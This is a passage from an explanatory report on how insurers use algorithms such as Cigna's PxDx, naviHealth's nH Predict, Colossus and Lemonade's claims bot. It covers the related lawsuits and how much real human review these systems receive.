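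Changing one bad entry in Cigna's list fixes the error for every later patient, while a trained model has no such entry to change. The reason for a PxDx flag is also visible, so a director who has the information and the time should find it easier to disagree with PxDx than with a model.

A law that defined AI as narrowly as the state regulators' survey did might not cover a system based on a simple list, even if that system denied hundreds of thousands of claims.

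### The lawsuits

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* began in a federal court in California in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's report. By June 2024 six patients were suing on behalf of everyone whose claims Cigna had denied through PxDx. In three counts, they asked for benefits that they said their plans owed them, and alleged that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, to follow the terms of the plans it administers, and had violated California's Unfair Competition Law.

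Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the whole case. It argued that PxDx only checks whether a plan covers a treatment, and that the plaintiffs had found nothing in their plans that forbids this. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California granted the motion in part and denied it in part (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Such a ruling does not decide the merits, as Courthouse News notes.

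Drozd dismissed the count for unpaid benefits for all six patients because none had identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, also lost the other two counts. The judge looked at evidence, not just their allegations, to decide whether they had standing to sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that the company had no such letters for their claims. The three patients offered no contrary evidence, so the judge found that PxDx had not processed their claims.

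But a letter may not tell a patient much. Rentsch says a 2016 denial letter indicated the use of PxDx, but he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's 2023 article. The judge dismissed his California count as filed too late but let the fiduciary count proceed, because receiving the letter did not prove that he actually knew of the alleged violation.

The plans included a promise that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, since the plaintiffs themselves said that doctors used PxDx to deny claims. Drozd disagreed. He wrote that even if Cigna had wide discretion to interpret the plans, it could not read them as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that the plaintiffs had also adequately alleged a breach of a California law that allows only a licensed clinician to deny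 care as medically unnecessary. On his reading of the allegations, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even oversee the algorithm.

Both conclusions depend on the plaintiffs' account of PxDx, including the disputed average. Cigna could still win by proving that its directors considered each claim, but under the ruling it would need evidence of what they did, not just their signatures.

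The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint again. That left Dababneh, Rentsch and a third patient, Abdulhussein Abbas, with the fiduciary count, and Dababneh and Abbas with the California count. The judge held that they could at least seek an order to stop Cigna from handling claims in this way. Only Dababneh and Rentsch appeared as plaintiffs when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026. That would leave both with the fiduciary count and only Dababneh with the California count.

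The plaintiffs in a related case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, filed in federal court in Connecticut in November 2023, also allege violations of ERISA and state unfair competition law. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The parties began exchanging evidence the same month, and the case now shares documents and witnesses with the California case, in which Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages.

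The next major dispute in California is whether Dababneh and Rentsch can represent a class of patients. Cigna says they can't, because the reasons for a denial differ by service and by claim. The plaintiffs reply that Cigna applied one process to everyone and never considered those individual differences. Under the schedule proposed in August, the plaintiffs would file their request by October 29, 2026, and written arguments would continue until March 2027. An earlier order had set the California trial for November 30, 2027. As of the August filing, neither court had decided the merits.

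## Predicted lengths of stay in nursing facilities

Cigna uses PxDx on bills for care that patients have already received. When a patient moves from a hospital to a nursing facility, the insurer decides on coverage during the stay, and may do so several times. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility after a three-day hospital stay, but only while the patient needs skilled care every day, so somebody has to judge when that need has ended. naviHealth makes that judgment for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans and many others. Its program, nH Predict, forecasts how long each patient will stay.

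### What nH Predict estimates

Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, founded naviHealth after paying $6 million for a small company with a forecasting algorithm. He offered to manage the care of insurers' members for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay, in return for a share of any savings. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Most public detail about naviHealth's methods comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, whose four stories from 2023 appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

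A naviHealth employee runs the program by entering the patient's main diagnosis and other illnesses, then answering questions from drop-down menus. The questions include how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether the patient can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The program searches a database of 6 million past patients for similar people and produces a six-page report. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, the program estimated a stay of 17 days.

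The report also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, their risk of returning to the hospital, and where similar patients went afterward. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed that February in a lawsuit over nH Predict, describes the program as a "care support tool" for planning a safe discharge. This is a sensible use, because a family that learns in the first week that a patient will probably come home in a wheelchair has time to build a ramp. Several former employees who criticized naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was helpful and that the problem was how the company applied it.

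Medicare coverage depends on whether a patient still needs daily skilled care that only a nursing facility can practically provide, and a forecast of how long similar patients stayed does not establish that. Past stays also reflect more than patients' health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave because they can't pay or have bad insurance. A program trained on their stays treats an early departure for lack of money as a normal recovery.

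As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of how accurate the forecasts were.

### How an average becomes a limit

Suppose that ten patients look alike in the program's data but need 6, 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 20, 30 and 45 days of care (these figures are invented). The average is 17 days, but seven of the patients are ready to leave sooner and three need longer.

The 17-day forecast exactly matches the average stay for the group of ten. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, the seven patients who recover quickly are unaffected, but the other three lose 3, 13 and 28 days. The insurer avoids paying for 44 of the 170 days, all of them for the patients who recover most slowly. If the shortened stays then enter the database, the forecast for the next such patient falls to 12.6 days, even though nobody has recovered any faster.

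Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On day 17 her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Medical notes from that month recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid.

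Security Health Plan had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care. Records obtained by STAT show that two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate while asserting that Walter had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. The doctor therefore saw the estimate and used it in the argument for a denial. This doesn't prove that the estimate decided the case, since the doctor could have reached the same view from the notes and mentioned the number as support. The case came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so it is weak evidence about UnitedHealth's later practice.

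Dolores Millam, who had a UnitedHealthcare plan, broke her leg in the summer of 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The program predicted a stay of 15 days, until about August 18. A couple of days after that date, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift, she received notice that payment had ended. She lost two appeals, one to the insurer and one to an outside Medicare contractor, before a judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay in full for the stay, which had cost almost $40,000. The contractor had agreed with the insurer, which suggests that the case was less obvious to some reviewers than to her daughter.

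Sometimes one fact about a patient matters more than any comparison with other people. LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, told Senate investigators about a patient whose stay was forecast at 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care, but LeadingAge said the plan did not cover all of it. In 2021, naviHealth employees complained to each other about similar denials for patients on intravenous antibiotics. A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of those complaints.

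One naviHealth training document told employees how to respond when a nurse said a patient was not safe to leave. They were to say, among other things, that the projections were based on a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair if the employee listens to the answer, but it makes the average stay the default and leaves the nursing home to prove that a patient is an exception, even though most patients in a varied group differ from the average.

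### Who can approve and who can deny

UnitedHealth's February 2026 filing gives the fullest account of the people who work alongside the program. About 2,300 clinicians work for naviHealth. Roughly 2,000 of them are care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. About 460 coordinators handle requests for admission, and 1,500 handle "continued stays", the cases of patients already in a facility. Coordinators may approve coverage but not deny it.

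A coordinator who can't determine that care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. Only the medical directors, who number about 122, may deny coverage. They train for 8 to 12 weeks when they join, partly under specialists in each type of facility, and the company says they review each patient's clinical information individually against Medicare's criteria.

UnitedHealth states that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care and that its medical directors decide "without relying on" the program. According to the filing, medical directors have "never" relied on nH Predict to deny care in prior authorization reviews, which concern admission. For continued stays, where a predicted discharge date matters most, the filing describes current practice but includes no such statement about the past.

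The filing also states that coordinators have not used the program for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it earlier. A January 2022 naviHealth presentation, obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes a sample case in which a coordinator runs nH Predict on a hospital patient to "determine optimal" placement. Such use is compatible with the company's account of its medical directors, because coordinators could have used the forecast and still left every denial to physicians.

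### What the review date changes

UnitedHealth acknowledges one use of nH Predict's forecast in continued stays, which is to help coordinators set the date by which they will collect records from the facility and either authorize more days or refer the case to a medical director. The company adds that coordinators make the final decision on the schedule, based on their clinical judgment, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments.

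An insurer has to choose a date to review each case, and the day when similar patients usually go home is a reasonable choice. But the date can change the outcome even if the reviewing physician never sees the predicted length of stay, because the insurer can end coverage only when someone reviews the case.

Suppose a patient needs 35 days of care, and each review has a 10% chance of wrongly finding her ready to leave. If the program predicts 17 days and naviHealth reviews her on days 17, 21, 25, 29 and 33, the chance that at least one review wrongly ends her coverage is 41%. If the program predicts 30 days for the same patient, and the same doctors review her on days 30 and 34, the chance is 19%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but in practice one doctor's mistake might make the next doctor's more or less likely. With fewer reviews, the insurer would also pay for more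 days that other patients no longer needed.

STAT's account ties the timing of reviews more closely to the predicted discharge date than UnitedHealth's does. STAT reported that naviHealth directed coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected. According to a training document, coordinators were to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a denial would not surprise the patient, and to discuss the date again 24 to 48 hours before the denial.

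Reviews can also resume after a patient wins an appeal. A former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new records immediately in such cases, and that a second denial almost always followed. In 2022 Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against naviHealth's denials and lost a third a few days later. He went home with a fever and was soon back in the hospital with bacterial meningitis. The company said it may deny coverage again for several reasons, such as when an obstacle to going home is gone or when it disagrees with Medicare's contractor.

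The coordinators also shape what the medical directors see. They can approve more days, which settles the matter at least until the next review, or refer the case to a physician, who can deny it. Coordinators could recommend more care when referring a case, but employees told STAT that physicians often overruled these recommendations. When employees complained about one physician in 2021, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said naviHealth trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

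### The 1% target

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that naviHealth's target for its coordinators in 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. It narrowed the target to less than 1% for 2023. The calculation combines all of a coordinator's patients, so if the algorithm projects a total of 100 days for ten patients, they may stay 101 days between them.

A coordinator can miss the pooled target by chance, even though it looks gentler than a limit on each patient. In the invented group of ten, the forecasts and the stays that patients need both total 170 days, so a coordinator could meet the target without cutting anyone's care short. But the 1% margin on a 17-day stay is about four hours. For a coordinator with 100 patients drawn from similar groups, chance alone would make the average stay needed differ from the forecast by about a day. More than 40% of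 coordinators would miss the target even if the forecasts were right on average and every patient left at the proper time. Coordinators can't control who gets pneumonia, so the obvious way to get back under the limit is to shorten the longest stays.

Over many thousands of patients, random differences mostly cancel out, so a gap of more than 1% would reflect more than chance. This fits naviHealth's explanation that the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The company said that if coordinators missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons. However, the less-than-1% figure also appeared in a document listing one coordinator's performance goals.

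Former employees said they could be disciplined or even fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one on length of stay, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so.

The patients suing UnitedHealth make the same allegation about discipline, but their complaint cites STAT's article, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, so it is not independent confirmation. The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, that figure is based on the share of denials that reviewers later reversed, and the same complaint says that 0.2% of patients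 appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* quotes a federal investigation's finding that plans reversed 97% of appealed naviHealth denials. That is not an error rate either, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

### Why rising denial rates do not settle the matter

UnitedHealthcare refused a growing share of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in these years, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations:

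| Year | Share of post-acute care requests denied |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 22.7% |

For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate in 2022 was nine times the rate in 2019. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019.

CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable over the same period, although the company required approval for many more requests. A change that affected every insurer equally would therefore not explain UnitedHealthcare's increase. The cause is probably something that affected UnitedHealthcare more than CVS, but nH Predict is only one possible explanation.

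The company was testing other software in 2021, including the sorting model whose first trials raised denials. naviHealth also had rules that did not use forecasts and could have raised denials even without nH Predict. STAT found that naviHealth's coordinators could not approve skilled nursing care for most people who already lived in nursing homes, or for patients with certain cognitive impairments or wounds, and had to send those requests to a physician. One current and one former employee said the physicians usually denied them. The company disputed this, said it did not know the denial rates, and said such cases were complex enough to need a doctor. It lifted the restrictions in November 2023.

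The rates also do not measure what the allegation about discharge dates describes, because they cover requests made before care begins, whereas Walter and Millam lost coverage during a stay. The figures for all post-acute care also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the program.

A better test would compare the date coverage ended with the date nH Predict projected. Patients' needs vary so widely around the average that recovery alone would be unlikely to produce a tight cluster of denials on the projected date. Such a cluster would show that the forecast affected when patients lost coverage, perhaps only by influencing when their cases were reviewed, but it would not show that any one denial was wrong.

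### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare decided about two and a half weeks after he began physical therapy that he could safely go home, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as paralyzed and weak. His appeal failed, and his family paid roughly $150,000 for him to stay in the facility for about another year, until his death.

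His estate and another family sued in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023, the day STAT reported the 1% target, and more patients' families later joined. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that medical records show the fractures, that he received physical therapy in early July 2022 and that his later care was not covered, but it denies liability.

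On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case. The federal Medicare Act overrides many state-law claims about how Medicare Advantage plans decide on benefits, and ruling on the dismissed claims would have required the court to judge whether the patients were entitled to more care. He let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in a contract. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court can compare that promise with what the company did without ruling on anyone's medical needs. In June 2025 Tunheim refused to reconsider and clarified that the contract claims cover only breaches of the terms in those documents.

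The human reviewer's role is central to the case. UnitedHealth frames the issue as whether it used nH Predict "in place of" physicians. If its medical directors examined each record and reached their own conclusions, the company has a strong defense, even if some conclusions were mistaken. The question would be harder if a physician signed every denial, but the forecast had determined when each case was reviewed and a target had encouraged the coordinator to refer cases to the physician. The judge in the Cigna case refused to accept that a doctor pushing a button was making a medical decision, but that ruling concerned other plans and does not bind the court in Minnesota.

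UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients' care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and the two sides then disputed which documents the company had to produce. Her *Order* of March 9 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce material on how nH Predict works, its developers' goals for it, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over records of coordinators' and medical directors' evaluations, pay and discipline, documents from its internal AI Review Board, and any projections it made of savings on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth.

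Elkins considered the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines irrelevant to a contract claim and did not order their production. The plaintiffs may still learn a good deal about what managers asked of their staff, but without the data and code, their experts will find it much harder to check whether the forecasts were accurate.

In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance because they paid for review by clinicians and did not get it. This theory of damages doesn't require proving that each denial was wrong. UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known of their theory for years and had raised this defense too late. The US District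 Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) shows that Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defense on September 1, 2026, without deciding whether it is sound.

She also moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to October 14 and told the parties to propose other changes to the timetable. Before that, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for asking to represent a class of patients and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. As of UnitedHealth's September answer, the court had not certified a class.

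### The parallel case against Humana

Members of Humana, which has contracted with naviHealth since 2017, filed a similar suit, *Barrows v. Humana*, in a federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. One plaintiff, Susan Hagood, was 80 when she left a North Carolina hospital in late 2022 after acute kidney failure and other illnesses. Her doctors recommended a long-term acute care hospital, but Humana would pay only for a nursing facility. Her son told STAT that Humana stopped paying for the facility after two weeks, while she was still incapacitated. An administrative law judge upheld the decision to stop paying. In response to the suit, Humana said that only physician medical directors issue its denials and that it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up and approve requests.

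More of this case has survived than of the one in Minnesota. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings let the members pursue claims of fraud and unjust enrichment as well as breach of contract and of good faith. They can therefore argue both that Humana broke the terms of their plans and that it wronged them by failing to disclose its use of AI in coverage decisions. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) from July gave the members until October 15, 2026, to ask to proceed as a class and Humana until January 13, 2027, to respond.

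## Adjusters and underwriters in property, motor and life insurance

Adjusters at property and motor insurers review the software's output, and the insurers describe their safeguards much as health insurers do. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) reports that they say they fully automate mainly simple approvals and leave the final say on anything that could hurt a policyholder to trained adjusters. Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that recent state laws requiring human review mostly cover only health insurance. Property insurers and their vendors disclose so little about how adjusters work with the software that outsiders can't easily tell how much real oversight there is.

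The NAIC's AI adoption figures for car, home and life insurers range from 58% to 88%. These are upper limits on the use of AI as the surveys defined it, because they count an insurer that is only considering a tool for pricing repairs from photos the same as one that uses it for every bumper repair.

### Photographs and repair prices

A program trained on photographs from past claims estimates the cost of repairing a damaged car. It identifies the damaged parts, estimates how bad the damage is, and recommends repairing or replacing each part. It then lists the work line by line and adds up the prices. If the total comes close to the car's value, the program may recommend treating the car as a total loss.

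Insurers have long estimated the cost of repairing damaged houses with Xactimate, an older program that depends more on the adjuster. The adjuster measures the rooms and selects the work needed, such as replacing drywall, and the program applies a list of local prices.

With either kind of program, an adjuster can usually add a missing item, change a repair to a replacement or ask for an inspection. These corrections work when the adjuster can see what is wrong, but a photograph of a bumper doesn't show a bent bracket behind it. A repair shop will find the bracket and ask the insurer for more money, but an owner who takes the payment and puts off the repair may never learn that the estimate was too low.

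Mistakes in the price list are harder for an adjuster to notice. If the list puts labor at $10 an hour less than local shops charge, every estimate that includes labor will be too low, but no single claim will look unusual. The adjuster may learn of the mistake only when several shops complain.

Insurers have also begun using language models to summarize claim files and draft messages to policyholders, which Schwarcz considers perhaps the most troubling of the new uses. These summaries carry the same risk of omissions as summaries of medical records.

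### The value of a totaled car

When a car is not worth repairing, the insurer owes the car's "actual cash value" before the crash. State Farm used valuation data from another company, Audatex, to calculate payments to some Tennessee drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Appeal in Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2025). The drivers objected to a "typical negotiation adjustment", which lowers the valuation on the theory that buyers usually bargain sellers down from the advertised price.

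An adjuster can check that the valuation has the right mileage and model, but the adjustment is not based on the condition of the particular car. With a hypothetical 5% adjustment, the owner of a $15,000 car would lose $750. Few people would hire a lawyer over that amount, so a challenge is practical mainly if many owners can sue together.

In April 2026 the full US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled, 10 to 7, that owners of totaled cars could not sue State Farm as a class over its valuations. The class had covered about 90,000 vehicles, but State Farm had a right to present evidence that it paid individual owners fair market value, as Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026) reports. The ruling did not settle whether the adjustment used in the valuations was accurate. Bongat (2026), in *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action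 over total-loss car valuations*, counts the Sixth Circuit as the sixth federal appeals court to block a class in this kind of dispute.

### Colossus

Injuries are harder to value than cars because pain has no market price. Adjusters used to rely mainly on experience. From the 1990s, Allstate and many other insurers used Colossus, a program sold by Computer Sciences Corporation. Gilinsky and Marlow explain in *Protecting Policyholders as AI Is Developed for Insurance Claims Handling* (2024) that Colossus produced a range of possible settlements for an injury claim based on comparable past injuries. Adjusters could still use their discretion.

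Insurers could also "tune" the program. In simplified form, Colossus scores the severity of an injury, and the insurer's settings convert the score into dollars. If an injury scores 100 points and each point is worth $100, the suggested figure is $10,000. If the insurer lowers the value of a point to $85, the figure for every such injury falls to $8,500. An adjuster who enters all the medical facts correctly will get the lower figure and may not know that the setting has changed.

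Tuning has a legitimate purpose, since settlements vary by place and over time, but critics said insurers abused it. In *Low Ball*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, Romano and Hunter (2012) argued that the move from adjusters' judgment to software had made it easy for insurers to underpay injury claims on a large scale. Romano, a former Colossus specialist at Allstate, called consistency "a legitimate goal" in the announcement of the report (Consumer Federation of America, 2012), but said that software salespeople privately acknowledged another attraction, the ability to "dial down" payments to thousands of people at a time. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) summarized the allegation as manipulating payouts through the tuning system.

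Gilinsky and Marlow, who represent policyholders, write that Allstate set the software to produce low estimates and gave adjusters incentives to rely on them exclusively. They attribute this finding to an investigation by David Berardinelli, another policyholders' lawyer. If the finding is correct, the adjusters had little discretion in practice.

Berardinelli's best-known evidence is more than 12,000 slides by McKinsey, the consulting firm Allstate hired in the mid-1990s to redesign its claims process. Allstate resisted releasing them even after a court order, and the court held it in contempt and fined it. McKinsey described the redesign in one slide as a "[z]ero-sum economic game" in which Allstate would gain and others must lose. According to Gilinsky and Marlow, the plan aimed to cut claim payments by an estimated 15 to 20%. That target covered the whole redesign, which also included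 fighting harder in court against people who challenged Allstate's offers, so it doesn't show how much Colossus itself lowered payments.

State regulators examined Allstate's handling of injury claims from the mid-1990s onward, focusing on Colossus. Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led the work, according to the Idaho Department of Insurance. After 18 months, Allstate agreed in October 2010 to pay $10 million to 45 states and change some procedures, Insurance Journal (2010) reported.

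The regulators' conclusions were milder than the critics'. Steve Nachman, a New York insurance official, told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators". They examined it and found some irregularities in its use but no "systemic or institutional underpayment of claims". New York's insurance department said that Allstate had tuned and managed the software inconsistently. Allstate emphasized another finding, that Colossus benefits the public through "increased objectivity and efficiency", according to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement*.

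The regulators had access to the company's operations, and Romano had worked with the program, so neither account is easy to dismiss. The two also differ in scope, since *Low Ball* describes what insurers in general can do with such software, while the regulators looked for a pattern of underpayment at one company. Uneven tuning could still have led to different offers for people with similar injuries without lowering the total that Allstate paid.

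The settlement terms suggest that the regulators saw the risk mainly in how Colossus was controlled. According to CLM, the terms covered the tuning process, audits, claims manuals, adjusters' proper use of Colossus, and regional managers' role in tuning it. The lead regulators were to examine Allstate every year for five years. Most of these terms concern the people who control the program, because an adjuster who carefully reviews one injury still can't see whether the settings are fair.

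### Claims that Lemonade settles without people

Lemonade sells renters, home, car and pet insurance through an app and is unusually open about automation. Its claims bot, AI Jim, takes the first report of 96% of losses. Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, states that at year-end "roughly 55% of our claims were automated" from start to finish. The share was about a third in 2020. The filing gives the 55% as a share of claims, which it says the bot often pays or declines within seconds, although Schwarcz describes it as a share of approvals.

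The word "declines" seems to contradict Lemonade's statement that it had never let AI "auto-reject" claims and never would. The statement followed a May 2021 tweet in which Lemonade said its AI could pick up "non-verbal clues" of fraud in the videos that customers record when they make a claim. Critics objected that reading honesty from faces is unreliable and biased. Lemonade replied that it had meant facial recognition, which flags claims made by the same person under different names so that human investigators can review them.

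Reporters then pointed to Lemonade's 2020 share-offering documents. Input's *Lemonade swears it totally isn’t using AI for phrenology* quotes the company's statement there that AI Jim handled the whole claim in about a third of cases, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention".

Lemonade responded that fixed rules, not AI, produce its automatic denials. In Claims Journal's *Lemonade’s Tweet About AI-Driven Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021), its finance chief, Tim Bixby, gave the examples of a loss that happened before the policy took effect and a loss smaller than the deductible. In a statement quoted by Mind Matters (2021), the company likewise said that its chatbot may reject a claim "based on rules".

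The distinction is reasonable for such cases. If a customer reports a $300 loss on a policy with a $500 deductible, the insurer owes nothing, and a human reviewer would have little to add. The distinction is less clear when the rule relies on information from a model. If software valued a stolen laptop at $450, the fixed deductible rule would reject the claim, but that result would depend on the software's valuation. Lemonade doesn't say in its filing whether this happens, or how many of its automated claims end in denial.

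Lemonade's filing describes what employees see when its bot, AI Jim, passes them a claim. AI Jim refers claims that it isn't authorized to settle or that raise concerns, and chooses an employee based on specialty, workload and schedule. The employee's screen shows instructions for the next steps, alerts about suspicious activity, risk indicators, information about the customer's behavior and, where possible, "coverage determinations". A Lemonade employee may therefore see the software's conclusion before forming one, whereas UnitedHealth says that its medical directors decide without relying on nH Predict.

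Lemonade says automation has cut its cost per pet claim from $65 to $14. Spending $65 to process a $100 vet bill is a lot, so adding a person to every decision would probably make small policies more expensive. Requiring human review only of denials would cost much less.

### Fraud scores and *Huskey v. State Farm*

Many insurers use models to flag claims for possible fraud. The model scores each claim on how closely it resembles past claims that investigators considered fraudulent. The insurer can pay low-scoring claims quickly and ask for receipts, inspections or interviews for high-scoring ones.

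Because most claims are honest, even a good model flags many honest people. If 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones, it flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. About three-quarters of the flagged claims are therefore honest. Investigators may clear all 490, and the insurer can truthfully say that the model denied nobody, but those claimants have waited longer and done more paperwork.

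Two Black homeowners in Illinois allege that State Farm's software distributes this burden unequally. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) summarizes their allegations. Hail damaged Jacqueline Huskey's roof in June 2021, and she heard nothing from State Farm for more than a month. An adjuster then estimated the damage inside her house but refused to inspect the roof from outside. Almost four months after the claim, State Farm agreed to pay for the interior only. In the meantime, water had leaked into her kitchen and bathrooms.

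In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off the townhouses of Riian Wynn and her neighbors. Wynn and a white neighbor, both insured by State Farm, filed claims on the same day. Wynn says the company asked her for more documents, estimates and inspections than the neighbor, took about three months longer and covered less of the cost. She had at least 50 contacts with its employees.

The plaintiffs also rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm homeowners in the Midwest:

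| Experience with a claim | White homeowners | Black homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm processed it within a month | 39% | 30% |
| State Farm asked for additional materials | 46% | 64% |
| At least three interactions with employees | 49% | 58% |

The difference in requests for materials is the strongest result, with a probability below 1% that chance alone would produce a difference this large. The probability is below 5% for processing times and below 10% for interactions, and many researchers would not accept the latter as significant. The survey alone isn't enough to show that software caused any of the differences. Adjusters' prejudices or differences in the kinds of damage that people reported could produce the same pattern.

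The plaintiffs argue that the link is the software State Farm uses to sort claims. They allege that its models use information correlated with race or learn from biased housing and claims data, and that employees treat claimants with "more suspicion and less courtesy" when their claims are flagged. On this account, people are involved throughout, but the software has already influenced how they see the claimant. Requiring a person to approve every denial would not prevent the alleged harm, which comes before any denial and may happen without one.

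State Farm denies discriminating. It told NPR Illinois (*State Farm accused of covert racial discrimination in claims processing*, 2022) that the suit does not reflect its values and that it is dedicated to "paying what we owe, promptly and courteously". In the *Joint Initial Status Report* (2023), filed by both sides, it says it never screened Huskey's or Wynn's claim for fraud. If that is right, a fraud model can't explain what happened to them, though a program that separates simple claims from complex ones still might.

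In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed parts of the case but let the main claim continue under a section of the Fair Housing Act that bans discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. At that stage, as in the Cigna case, the court assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

State Farm next sought to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to machine learning and AI, while the plaintiffs wanted a much broader search. In February 2024, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani compromised on any algorithmic tool for separating potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones. In his order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, he wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure" either.

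In January 2025 a different magistrate judge granted State Farm a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for more evidence, according to the court's *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026. Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* also describes the case as at that stage, and says it focuses on State Farm's automated claims tools. No court has ruled on whether State Farm discriminated.

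### How underwriters work with models

Underwriters use software before any claim is made. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a process in which an underwriter enters an applicant's details into a program, the program recommends coverage and a premium, and the underwriter decides whether to accept the recommendation. Underwriters can usually rely on the program for common products such as car insurance, but they need to do more of their own analysis for complex ones, such as insurance for workplace injuries.

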